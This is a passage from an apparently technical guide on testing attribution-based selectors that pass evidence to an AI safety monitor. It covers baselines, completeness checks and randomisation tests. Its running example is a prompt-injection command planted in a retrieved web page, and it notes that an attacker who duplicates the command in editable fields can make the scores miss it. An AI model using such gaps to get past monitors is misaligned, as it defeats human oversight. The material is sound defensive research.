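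The scaling test uses the path from $(0, 0, 0)$. Each harmful phrase has a slope of 1 in the first half of the path and 0 in the second, so its average slope is 0.5. A selector with a budget of one position passes a harmful phrase.

The baseline $(1, 0, 0)$ already contains one of the phrases. That phrase scores zero because its value is the same at both ends of the path, so step 4 multiplies its slope by zero. The other phrase's value changes, but the first term stays at its maximum throughout, so the slope for that phrase is zero too. The selector therefore passes the harmless word to the monitor and leaves out both phrases, which are the evidence.

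Both rows satisfy completeness exactly, so the builder can't use completeness to choose a baseline. The first row divides up the effect of the whole text, and the second divides up the effect of what the text adds to a command already there.

A builder could end up with the second kind of baseline by accident. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of vision-language models, keeps the chat template and special tokens in its baseline but replaces the user's text with padding and the image with a black one. This is sensible because the model still has its instructions at every point on the path. But in a monitor, the parts kept fixed might include a file name or tool description that an attacker can edit. If the attacker planted the same command there and in a web page, the two copies would be in the same position as the two phrases in the second row. The baseline should therefore replace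 all text that an outsider could have written.

### Baselines for text

In an image, black pixels are a fairly natural stand-in for nothing. Text has no equivalent, and researchers use several substitutes.

| Baseline | What the scores compare the text with | What they tend to miss | Does training include such inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding | No embedding at all | Tokens with short embeddings | No |
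| Padding token | A row of filler | Filler already in the text | Rarely, because training usually hides padding from attention |
| Mask token | A text with every word blanked out | Masks already in the text | Only in models that learn to fill in masks |
| Mean embedding | The average of the vocabulary | Tokens close to the average | No |
| Sample of ordinary inputs | Typical traffic | Whatever is common in the sample | Yes |
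| Matched harmless prompt | The same text without the threat | Everything the two texts share | Yes |

The last column describes only the baseline. For all six baselines, the points between the baseline and the real text are blends of embeddings, which don't occur in ordinary training.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended the zero embedding, although they noted that it isn't a valid input. They reasoned that training tends to leave unimportant words with short embeddings, so an embedding of length zero should represent a word with no importance. They used this baseline on a small question classifier and a translation system. The argument is weaker for current chat models, because RMSNorm removes the length of an embedding before the first layer uses it.

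The large gradients near zero that complicate the scaling test also distort the scores. Liu and colleagues found that these gradients dominated the total, gave the earliest tokens too much weight, and obscured the decisive word "Columbia". Liu and colleagues conclude that the method can work when the path stays close to the training data but performs poorly for large language models.

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) still used the zero embedding as its baseline, with 50 steps, to find which words lead Phi-3 models to classify a prompt as an evaluation or as real deployment. The study set the gradients of the surrounding instructions to zero so that only the prompt received scores. These scores don't add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, because the instructions' share is missing. Keeping the instructions unchanged in the baseline $x'$ also gives them a score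 of zero, but the prompt's scores then add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

Padding is another common choice. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) calls it the typical baseline and uses the resulting attribution scores to select segments of a model's written reasoning to train on. If a model has no padding token, *Real Images, Worse Judgments* uses the end-of-text token instead. That token may not be neutral, since models can learn that an unrelated document begins after it.

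Using a matched harmless prompt as the baseline makes a selector seem much better than it is. Suppose the baseline is the 400-token transcript with only the 16 tokens of the planted command replaced. At the embedding level, the other 384 positions are identical in both texts and score exactly zero, so the selector finds the command only because the person who built the baseline had already marked it. This baseline is more useful with hidden states from a later layer, where attention has spread the difference to later positions and the scores can show which of those positions carry information about the command.

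### How much the choice changes

Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, compared four of these baselines. Their model, built on RoBERTa, rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. They ran integrated gradients with 300 steps on four sets of tweets, film-review sentences and personal stories. They measured how much the rating changed when they removed the top-scoring words, and how close it stayed to the original when they kept only those words.

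Zero, padding and mean embeddings worked about equally well as baselines, while the mask was slightly but consistently worst. This is mildly reassuring, but most of the texts were under 70 tokens and the model was small, with a single numerical output. Baselines with similar average results can also differ greatly in which words rank highest on a particular text.

The mask baseline did poorly even though RoBERTa was pretrained to fill in masked words. That pretraining masks only about 15% of the tokens in a text, so a text consisting entirely of masks is still unlike the texts in its training.

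Aghababaei and colleagues chose the zero embedding partly because the model's output on it was closest to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues also advise checking that the output on the baseline is near zero, since the scores then add up to the output being explained. This advice suits a probability or a rating but not a log-probability, which is zero when the model is certain. With a logit difference between agreeing and refusing, zero means the two are equally likely, which is a reasonable neutral point.

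### The missing representation of absence

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that the difficulty comes from how models are trained, not only from the choice of token. Most chat models are autoregressive, so they learn to predict each token from the real tokens before it. Their training doesn't normally include inputs with a position left blank, so they have no learned response to missing information. When a selector blanks out a command and the output changes, part of the change may be a reaction to the strange input, and the measurement alone can't separate this from the effect of losing the command.

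One way to get a meaningful baseline is to train a different kind of model. Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model, which learns to restore text after a random share of its tokens, from none to all, has been replaced by a mask. It therefore learns to treat the mask as "no information at this position". *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies integrated gradients to models of this type, with a fully masked prompt as the baseline. Completeness then means that the scores add up to the effect of replacing the masks with the prompt.

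The argument is a convincing warning about autoregressive models, but it doesn't show that the error is large enough to push every evidence position out of the top $k$. It also supports replacing tokens with masks more directly than it supports integrated gradients, because training on masks exposes the model only to the endpoints of the path. A point halfway between the embeddings of the mask and "send" is still a blend that never occurred in training. Moreover, someone building a monitor usually can't retrain the model being monitored. They could fine-tune a copy, but the scores would then apply to the copy.

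*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the need for an absence token by using only real tokens as alternatives. It compares the probability of the reply given the actual token with its probability when that position could hold any token in the vocabulary, weighted by the model's own probabilities. A monitor that relies on this method could overlook tokens that are easy to guess from the surrounding words, because knowing them adds almost nothing. For example, "words" in a command to send "passwords" could score near zero. The method can also miss a command that appears twice, as can removing one copy at a time.

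### Averaging over baselines

If no single input represents the absence of signal, a selector can average the attributions from many baselines. Expected gradients does this by averaging integrated gradients over baselines sampled from a reference distribution, usually the data itself. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that these averaged scores add up to the model's output on the real text minus its average output on the baselines.

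In the toy model, suppose a share $p$ of the baselines are $(1, 0, 0)$ and the rest are $(0, 0, 0)$. The average scores are

$$0.5(1 - p), \quad 0.5(1 - p) \quad \text{and} \quad 0.1.$$

The harmful phrases rank above the harmless word as long as $p$ is below 0.8. A sample of baselines can therefore include a fair number of contaminated texts without hiding the evidence, but a contaminated text used as the only baseline always hides it.

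The sample should resemble the part of the transcript it replaces. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) cites work in particle physics that averaged over ordinary background events and got more meaningful scores than with a zero baseline. For the planted command, the equivalent would be ordinary web pages cut to the length of the real page. The replacement text won't line up grammatically, so position 215 might hold "send" in one page and a comma in another, but averaging over many pages evens out these mismatches. Averaging needn't take more compute than using one baseline, because the selector can pair each step with a new page and a random point on its path. Fifty gradients would then cover fifty pages, although the scores would be noisier.

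### Changing the path or the reference point

Other methods keep the baseline but replace the straight line. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) proposes following the shortest path under a distance that depends on the model's gradients, and the resulting scores still satisfy completeness. For text, discretized integrated gradients uses a path that stays near the embeddings of real words. Aghababaei and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it requires a compute-intensive search for nearby words and had not consistently improved results in earlier tests on RoBERTa.

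A better path can reduce the influence of strange intermediate inputs, but it can't correct for a bad baseline. In the toy model, $a$ stays at 1 along any path from $(1, 0, 0)$ to $(1, 1, 1)$ on which no input decreases. The first term therefore stays constant, and both harmful phrases score zero.

Martino and Tschiatschek instead define the absence of information by the model's output, so they don't need to choose a blank input. Their method starts at the real input and gradually alters it until the model's prediction is as close as possible to uniform over all classes, then adds up the gradients along the way. They tested it on six image classifiers, and it did best on one measure but was only competitive on the others.

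Martino and Tschiatschek allow references other than a uniform prediction, which would be a strange target for a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. One option is a tie between two classes, so a monitor for jailbreaks could use a tie between agreeing and refusing. No one appears to have tried this, and the embeddings altered to produce the tie would probably not correspond to any real text.

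Cui and Fan (2026) defend the zero input in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*. They argue that every attribution has a baseline, stated or not, and that the natural one for an image is a pixel value of zero. The model's output on that input, $F(x')$, is then the baseline output, whatever its value. An object detector, for example, still reports boxes and class scores for a completely black image. This is a useful reminder to record $F(x')$, but the argument for zero doesn't carry over to text, because a zero in an embedding doesn't mean anything is missing.

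Cui and Fan also propose judging methods by attribution error, the difference between the sum of the scores and the change they should account for. This measure is a good test of the arithmetic but a poor way to choose a baseline. Both baselines in the toy model have zero error. In the comparison by Aghababaei and colleagues, the mask baseline had the smallest error of the four but gave the worst ranking of words.

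### Deletion tests have baselines too

Experiments may not settle which baseline to use, because the tests themselves depend on a similar choice. A deletion test replaces the top-ranked parts of the input one after another and measures how fast the output falls. An insertion test starts from a blank input and restores the top-ranked parts first. Both tests need values to stand in for the missing parts, and *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2024) found that the choice of these values can decide which attribution method scores best.

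They proved it for the simplest possible model, a weighted sum of the inputs. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2, \qquad x_1 = 0.1, \quad x_2 = 2.$$

Replacing $x_1$ with zero changes the output by 0.3, and replacing $x_2$ with zero changes it by 2. Gradient times input and integrated gradients from zero both correctly rank $x_2$ first. If the tester instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to an input of the same model, the expected changes are 1.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, because the noise averages 0.5. These changes don't depend on the size of the input, so the plain gradient gives the better order.

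Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, using over 2,000 images. The methods' deletion rankings varied strongly with what replaced the deleted pixels. Insertion rankings were more stable, but that was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training data, so the score mostly rewarded methods that quickly made the image look normal again.

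None of the standard replacements that were tested both removed information well and kept the image realistic. Those that removed more information moved the image further from the training data. Filling the gap with a generative model didn't solve the problem either. In one example, the classifier recognised a husky by the snow around it, and the generative model replaced the snow with more snow. Similarly, a language model asked to fill in a missing command could write another command.

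For a weighted sum with weights $w_i$, replacing input $i$ with $x'_i$ changes the output by $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, which is the input's integrated-gradients score from the baseline $x'$. A deletion test that uses the selector's own baseline therefore favours the selector. The builder should use a different replacement for the test, or avoid replacements by measuring the selector's recall on transcripts where the threat's location is known.

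### Choosing tokens for steering

*GrAInS* provides some evidence that integrated gradients can choose tokens that are useful for a purpose other than explanation, in this case steering a model. It finds the tokens that most push the model towards a preferred answer and those that most push it towards an undesirable one. It then replaces each group in turn, records how the hidden states change, and uses principal component analysis to find the main direction of change for each group. It uses the difference between the two directions to steer the model on new inputs. An ablation on Llama-3.1-8B varied only how the tokens were chosen. The table gives the mean accuracy on three tests, covering truthfulness, toxicity and faithfulness to a given context.

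| How the tokens were chosen | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 59.75% |
| SmoothGrad | 58.17% |
| Plain gradient | 55.36% |
| At random | 52.81% |
| No steering | 50.08% |

Integrated gradients improved on random choice by about seven points, compared with two and a half for the plain gradient. These results used only three tokens of each kind per example and five integration steps, far fewer steps than the scores usually need to converge. SmoothGrad was slightly better on the context test, at 71.13% against 70.94%.

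The result is encouraging for small budgets, but steering differs from monitoring. *GrAInS* combines 50 examples into one direction, so poor token choices in a few of them do little harm, whereas a monitor has to find the evidence in each transcript separately. The method also replaces the chosen tokens with a baseline, which may favour a score that measures change from a baseline. The ablation doesn't compare baselines, and *GrAInS* lists dependence on the baseline as a limitation.

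### Checking a baseline before using it

The number of steps should be settled first, because too few steps can look like a disagreement between baselines. The completeness error is

$$E = \frac{\left|\sum_i s_i - \big(F(x) - F(x')\big)\right|}{\left|F(x) - F(x')\right|}.$$

In the toy model with the baseline $(0, 0, 0)$, five steps give scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. They add up to 0.9 instead of 1.1, an error of 18%. With 51 steps, the error is 1.8%. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 steps to get within 5%, and used 100 to 1,000 for their translation system.

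The builder should double the number of steps until $E$ is below 5% and the top $k$ positions stop changing. The ranking can settle before the error does. In the toy model, five steps already rank the phrases correctly. Aghababaei and colleagues found that the quality of the word ranking hardly changed beyond 50 steps, while the error kept falling until about 300. A small error doesn't guarantee a stable ranking, since mistakes at different positions can cancel in the sum. If $F(x)$ and $F(x')$ are nearly equal, $E$ can be very large even when the difference in its numerator is small, so that difference is worth recording too.

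Next, the builder should run at least three baselines with different weaknesses. For the transcript with the planted command, these could be padding, the mean embedding and an average over ordinary web pages. Each replaces the whole retrieved page and leaves the chat markers and the system message unchanged.

Suppose each baseline selects 20 of the 400 positions, with these overlaps:

| Selections compared | Positions in common |
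|---|---|
| Padding and mean embedding | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Padding and ordinary pages | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Mean embedding and ordinary pages | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All three | 6 of 20 (30%) |

Two random selections would share only about one position, so the baselines agree far more than they would by chance. But most of what the reader receives still depends on the choice of baseline. The three selections together cover $60 - 14 - 9 - 8 + 6 = 35$ different positions, and only six appear in all three. The builder should report these figures for a whole set of test transcripts and check which positions overlap, because the agreement means little if, for example, four of the six shared positions are commas that rank high on every page.

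Running three baselines with 32 steps each takes 76,800 token-passes for this transcript, more than the 52,000 needed to verbalize all 400 positions at 130 tokens per passage. Comparing baselines is therefore suited to testing rather than routine monitoring.

Selections from different baselines can overlap heavily and still be wrong. In the toy model, the baselines $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$ agree perfectly, but both select the harmless word. The builder should calculate selector recall for each baseline on test transcripts with a known threat, and keep the baseline that most often passes an evidence position to the monitor. If no baseline clearly does better than a single gradient, the extra steps aren't worth the compute.

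## Testing whether the scores depend on what the model learned

A ranking can be the same for every baseline and still depend little on what the model learned. A selector might favour commas, chat markers or the first few tokens because of the network's architecture, and do so even in an untrained network. A randomisation test can reveal this.

### Randomising weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the test for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map displays attribution scores as an image, with one score per pixel. The researchers compared maps from a trained network with maps from a network that had the same architecture but random weights. In the cascading version, they randomised the output layer first, then each layer below it in turn down to the input, and drew a new map after each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3,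 a large image classifier. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained, to see how much each layer mattered to the map.

In their second test, they shuffled the training labels, then trained a new network until it fitted more than 95% of the shuffled examples. Such a network has memorised its training images and can only guess on new ones. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't reflect the relation between images and labels.

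They measured the similarity of two maps in three ways. Spearman's rank correlation compares how the maps rank the pixels, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. They computed it on both the signed scores and their absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns, and the third measure compares the directions of edges.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
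| Plain gradient | Slope of the class score at each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at the last convolutional layer | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Discards negative gradients at every ReLU | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the two previous maps | Failed |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | As defined for text | Mixed |

In the mixed cases, the outline of a bird was still visible after many layers had become random, and the rank correlation of the absolute values of the scores stayed high. But the correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

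A monitor's builder can easily randomise a language model's weights, but can't retrain the model on shuffled text. Shuffling labels is still practical when the target output is a probe's score. A linear probe on a hidden state of about 4,000 numbers can fit almost any labels for up to about 4,000 examples, so it will memorise shuffled labels much as the image networks did. If the selector picks the same positions with a probe trained on shuffled labels as with the real one, its choices depend at most on the language model, not on what the probe learned about harm. Randomising the language model's weights alone wouldn't reveal this problem.

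### Why some methods behave like edge detectors

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness without using a model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembled the maps from guided backpropagation. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained why in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*.

Take a small patch of an image, $y$, and a layer of random filters $w_i$. A filter fires on the patch if $w_i \cdot y > 0$, and the class score adds up the filters' responses with random output weights $v_i$. The plain gradient at the patch is

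$$\sum_{i:\; w_i \cdot y > 0} v_i\, w_i.$$

About half of the $v_i$ are negative, so the terms mostly cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation avoids this cancellation by dropping the terms with negative $v_i$. The remaining filters all fired on the patch, so each points partly in the direction of $y$, and their components in other directions average out. The sum is therefore roughly proportional to $y$, and the map is a copy of the image. This happens for any set of output weights, so the class doesn't matter. For colour patches of 3 by 3 pixels, Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand filters is enough to keep the error below 0.1.

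The plain gradient can also highlight edges. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one 3-by-3 filter and a ReLU, then sums the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby units fired. In a flat region, either all of them fire or none do, so neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. At an edge, the set of units that fire changes, and the gradient changes with it.

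Other changes to the backward pass cause a related problem. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) tested several modified rules and found that, over many layers, all except DeepLIFT converge to a matrix of rank one. The output of such a matrix points in the same direction whatever signal enters it, and only its size changes. A selector with this defect would rank the positions identically whether the target was a polite summary or a tool call that leaks passwords.

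Guided backpropagation is unlikely to cause trouble in current language models, because most of them use GELU or SiLU instead of ReLU. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues observed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) that it behaves like the plain gradient in EfficientDet-D0, a detector without ReLUs. But GIM and AttnLRP, the modified backward passes that did well on hate-speech classification, should undergo a randomisation test before anyone uses them in a selector. A quick first check is to change the target output and see whether the selected positions change.

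### Zeros, signs and long embeddings

The mixed result for integrated gradients was already in dispute. An earlier workshop paper by some of the same researchers, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported similar explanations for random and trained networks. In a reply, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) attributed this finding to two choices in the analysis.

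The first choice was to include pixels that score zero whatever the network has learned. Nearly 80% of a typical handwritten-digit image is black, and when the baseline is also black, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero. These shared zeros inflate the rank correlation. If two random lists of positive numbers have half their entries set to zero in the same places, their correlation is above 0.8. The second choice was to take absolute values of the scores. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero. Adebayo and colleagues then reported results with and without signs in their full paper.

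The same error is easy to make with text. If the baseline keeps the system message and chat markers unchanged, those positions score zero for every model, so the comparison should leave them out.

Sundararajan and Taly found a correlation of about 0.4 between the absolute scores of trained and random networks, even without the black pixels. Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope by the input, and both networks receive the same input. Multiplying one image by two unrelated lists of random numbers gave a correlation of 0.424, so the shared input accounts for nearly all of the correlation between the networks' scores.

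In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the test on text, using the language model BERT, which they fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. After they randomised just the top layer, the median similarity between the old and new token scores was close to zero, both for integrated gradients and for a version that doesn't multiply by the input. They suggest that multiplying by the input matters less for text than for images because a token's score is the sum of the products across its embedding, and positive and negative products cancel.

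This is encouraging, but two selections can overlap more than chance predicts even when the correlation between their scores is zero. Suppose 20 of 200 positions have embeddings three times as long as the others, and two random models each give every position an independent random gradient. Under gradient times input, scores at the 20 positions vary three times as widely, so those positions reach the top more often in both models. The expected correlation of the signed scores is zero, but two selections of ten positions share about 1.5 on average, compared with 0.5 by chance, and about 3.2 if the selector ranks by absolute value. A test of the selector should therefore count the positions in common instead of relying on a correlation over the whole text.

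### Tasks that hide the difference

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the images in the original tests made some methods look worse than they were. A handwritten-digit image contains only a digit, so a correct map highlights the digit, and a map from a random network might too. Similar maps from trained and random networks are therefore little evidence about the method. In causal terms, the task affects both what the trained model looks for and which images the tester uses, so it confounds the comparison.

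They designed tasks in which a trained network should look somewhere different from a random one:

- In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits, and the network had to say whether the image was complete.
- In another, they sometimes added a shape next to the digit, and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy.
- In a third, they paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of the two determined the label.

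Guided backpropagation passed the test on these tasks, producing maps that highlighted the relevant object and differed visibly from those of a random network. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a useful method must depend on the model. They conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, since both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient pass when the task is suitable. Their evidence is mainly example images without similarity scores, so it refutes the claim that guided backpropagation always ignores the model but does not show how often the method responds correctly.

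Padmanabhan and colleagues also found that a method's result depended on the network. They scored maps from object detectors by eye, giving higher scores for greater sensitivity to the weights. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN. The scores come from only 15 detections for each combination of method and detector, but they vary enough to discourage assuming that a method that passes on one model will pass on another.

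Testing a text selector on transcripts that contain little besides an attack would repeat the problem with the digits. A better test uses transcripts with several things a model could respond to, such as a user's request and a planted command, which a random model hasn't learned to tell apart.

### What survives top-down randomisation

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the randomisation test disagreed with deletion tests, in which they blurred the highest-scoring regions of images. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, the family that includes AttnLRP, clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in the deletion tests. Guided backpropagation had done worse than those three methods on the randomisation test.

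The first of two proposed explanations is that the similarity measures favor noise. SSIM contains a term for how much two maps vary together, and this term is zero for unrelated noise, so a method that returned random scores would get an excellent result. Noisy gradients therefore have an advantage that has nothing to do with the model.

The other explanation is that a network with random upper layers keeps much of what it learned. The lower layers still extract the same features, and any pixel they ignore stays irrelevant. Large activations also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues' theorem covers two groups with the same number of activations, where those in one group are at least ten times as large as those in the other. It implies that when the larger activations contribute positively to a randomly weighted unit, the smaller ones have at most about a 3% chance of contributing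 more. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should hardly change.

Language models have skip connections around every attention and feed-forward step, and some have abnormally large hidden states at the first token. Randomising one layer out of 32 may therefore change little, so an unchanged selection wouldn't be evidence against the selector. Randomising all the layers at once is a clearer test. The builder should also record how much the target output changed.

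Later work has responded to these criticisms in different ways. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two new versions. One averages the scores over 50 noisy copies of each image before comparing them, to reduce the advantage of noisy methods. With this change, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did noticeably worse. The other avoids comparing maps at all. It measures the entropy $\xi$ of the scores, meaning how evenly they spread over a set of value ranges, before and after full randomisation:

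$$q = \frac{\xi_{\text{random}} - \xi_{\text{trained}}}{\xi_{\text{trained}}}.$$

A positive $q$ means that the scores became more disordered after randomisation removed the model's training, which is the desired result. The ranking of methods changed considerably between versions of the test, and guided backpropagation moved above the plain gradient in the entropy version. Every method's scores changed at least somewhat under randomisation, so Hedström and colleagues count all the methods as passing a yes-or-no test, which is the only use that Binder and colleagues recommend. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses the cascading test but omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings.

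The entropy version is a poor fit for a selector, because the distribution of scores can change completely while the top ten positions stay the same.

### Counting shared positions

For a selector, the test is simple to run:

1. Select $k$ of the $n$ positions in each transcript with the trained model.
2. Replace the model's weights with random ones and select again with the same target output and formula.
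3. Count the positions that appear in both selections, and compare the average with chance.

If the two selections are unrelated, each of the $k$ positions in the first has a chance of $k/n$ of appearing in the second. The expected number in common is therefore

$$k \cdot \frac{k}{n} = \frac{k^2}{n}.$$

With 200 positions and 10 selected, the expected overlap by chance is $10^2/200 = 0.5$ positions. Two unrelated selections share no position 59% of the time, one position 33% of the time, and three or more only about 1% of the time. An average of four shared positions over many transcripts would be strong evidence that something other than learning determines much of the choice. If the selector skips punctuation or template tokens, $n$ should include only the positions it can choose. With 100 eligible positions, the expected overlap doubles to 1.

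Token identity is one possible cause of a high overlap, for example if the same rare words or chat markers rank high in every model. Embedding size is another, as in the calculation with the long embeddings. Position in the text can matter too, because attention in a chat model only looks backwards. A freshly initialised model has small weights, so its attention is close to uniform. Suppose that each of two layers adds to every position the plain average of all positions up to and including it. The influence of position $j$ on the last position $n$ is then

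$$\frac{1}{n}\left(2 + \sum_{t=j}^{n} \frac{1}{t}\right) \quad \text{for } j < n.$$

With 200 positions, this is $7.88/200$ for the first position and $2.70/200$ for the hundredth. Before the model has learned anything, the first token has about three times the influence of the hundredth because more positions can attend to it.

Some further checks help to separate the causes:

| Possible cause of the overlap | Check |
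|---|---|
| Token identity | See whether the same tokens rank high in unrelated transcripts |
| Embedding size | Rank positions by embedding length alone and count how many the selector also picks |
| Position in the text | Move a passage and see whether the selector follows it or keeps choosing the old place |

It also helps to run the test twice, once with the original embeddings and once after giving every token in the vocabulary a new random embedding of similar length. The second run removes the effect of embedding size, so any overlap that remains probably comes from the architecture or the layout of the transcript.

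Five random models are a sensible minimum, since one set of random weights may be unusual. A single-gradient selector takes 480,000 token-passes to score 200 transcripts of 200 positions each with the trained model and five random ones. That is less compute than verbalizing four transcripts of 1,000 positions each in full.

*qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports this kind of overlap for an image transformer, using the top 10% of patches from each of 28 images, so the overlap expected by chance is 0.10.

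| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Token Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

RISE estimates importance by masking random parts of the image. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of scores treated as vectors, rates its maps as almost identical before and after randomisation, yet its top patches overlap no more than chance. Smooth maps with nearly equal scores everywhere can produce this combination. Integrated gradients has the lowest cosine similarity, and *qZACH-ViT* describes it as the most clearly sensitive to the model's weights, but its top patches overlap more than twice as much as chance. Judged by the patches it would select, it looks less sensitive to the weights than its cosine similarity implies.

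### Evidence from models that generate sequences

Randomisation tests of token attribution appear to be scarce for decoder language models, which generate text from left to right, as most chat models do. Recent work on these models tends to change the input instead of the weights. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) compares attribution methods by perturbing the input to models such as GPT-J and Llama-3.1. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) replaces the embeddings of the most important tokens with zeros and measures the change in the probability of the correct next token. These experiments measure whether the chosen tokens affect the output, but not how many of them the method would also choose on an untrained model. The test on BERT is the closest published substitute among language models, but it uses short film-review sentences, which give a selector little opportunity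 to choose the wrong tokens.

In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026), neural networks plan delivery routes for vehicles that must visit 50 customers, choosing one stop at a time. Afifi used gradients to find the customer with the most influence on each choice, altered that customer's data and recorded how often the choice changed. As a control, Afifi repeated the procedure on networks with random weights.

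| Type of encoder | Choices changed, trained | Choices changed, random | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 47% | 27% | about 1.7 |
| Graph | 49% | 12% | about 4.2 |
| Graph with mixture of experts | 47% | 14% | about 3.5 |

All three networks passed, but the attention encoder, the most similar to a language model, had by far the lowest ratio. Afifi concludes that part of its saliency comes from the architecture rather than from learning.

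The ratio compares how often choices changed, so it can't show how many of the same customers the trained and random networks selected. It may also be low because a random network probably assigns many stops nearly equal probability, so a tiny change can put a different one first. Altering the top customer lowered the log-probability of the original choice by 6.18 in the trained attention network, but by only 0.01 in the random one. Some of the 27% may therefore come from near-ties and have little to do with architectural saliency.

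Afifi also compared networks trained the same way from different random starts. They agreed on the most influential customer only about half the time. Low overlap with a random model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much trained models agree with each other. For a language model, two checkpoints from late in training could provide that comparison, if available.

### What a pass leaves open

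A selector that picks positions at random passes the test, because its overlap is always at chance level. To rule this out, the builder can reword each transcript slightly and select again with the trained model. The overlap between the trained model's two selections should be much higher than its overlap with a random model's selection. If both overlaps are near chance, the scores are mostly noise.

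Stable scores that depend on the weights can still miss the evidence. In the toy model, $f = \min(1, a+b) + 0.1c$, the plain gradient at full input selects the harmless word $c$. Now replace the weights with random ones, for example

$$f_{\text{random}} = \min(1,\, 0.3a + 0.2b) + 0.1c.$$

The first term no longer reaches its maximum, so the gradients are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the selector picks the harmful phrase $a$. The two selections do not overlap, which is the best possible result on the test. Yet the selector misses the attack when it uses the trained model, because learning caused the first term to saturate.

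Scores can also pass this test when the target output is badly chosen. If the target is the opening of an ordinary summary, the scores can reflect what the model learned about summaries, which doesn't help find a planted command.

Researchers can also design a method to do well on the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input so that the outline of a digit disappears when the network has learned from random data. Removing the outline improves the map for a person reading it, but doesn't show that the remaining pixels are the right ones.

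### When a failing selector still finds the evidence

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) points out that failing the test shows only that, for one combination of method, model and task, the network's built-in tendencies are strong enough to produce a plausible result without training. It doesn't prove that the method generally ignores the weights.

Those tendencies can help when the evidence is in a predictable place. If an assistant's transcripts always put retrieved pages in the same segment, and attackers usually plant commands near the top of the page, a selector that favours those positions will often pass an evidence position to the reader, and may do so just as well with random weights. The structural ranker succeeded on several datasets because of the same kind of regularity.

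The sensible response to such a failure is usually to drop the gradients and select text by the transcript's structure alone. Comparing the selector's recall with trained and random weights shows how much the builder would lose. Suppose the selector finds evidence in 90 of 100 test transcripts with the trained model and in 85 with a random one. Training accounts for a net gain of only five transcripts, and a structural ranker might find the evidence in most of the other 85. But most of those 85 detections could depend on the command being in its usual place, so the builder should repeat the comparison with the command in different places before deciding that the gradients add too little.

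## What to do when attention and gradients disagree

A gradient selector that passes a randomisation test can still rank positions very differently from the model's attention weights. Attention is a convenient second ranking because the model computes it during an ordinary forward pass. But the two measure different things, and a disagreement doesn't show which one picks the positions that contain the evidence.

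### What one attention head passes on

At each position, an attention head gives a raw score $u_j$ to every position $j$ that it can see. A softmax turns the scores into weights $a_j$, which are positive and add up to 1. Each position also has a value vector $v_j$, which holds the information the head can copy from it. The head's output is

$$o = \sum_j a_j v_j.$$

The weight $a_j$ measures how strongly the head copies from position $j$, but not whether the copied information affects the reply. Position $j$ contributes $a_j v_j$ to the head's output.

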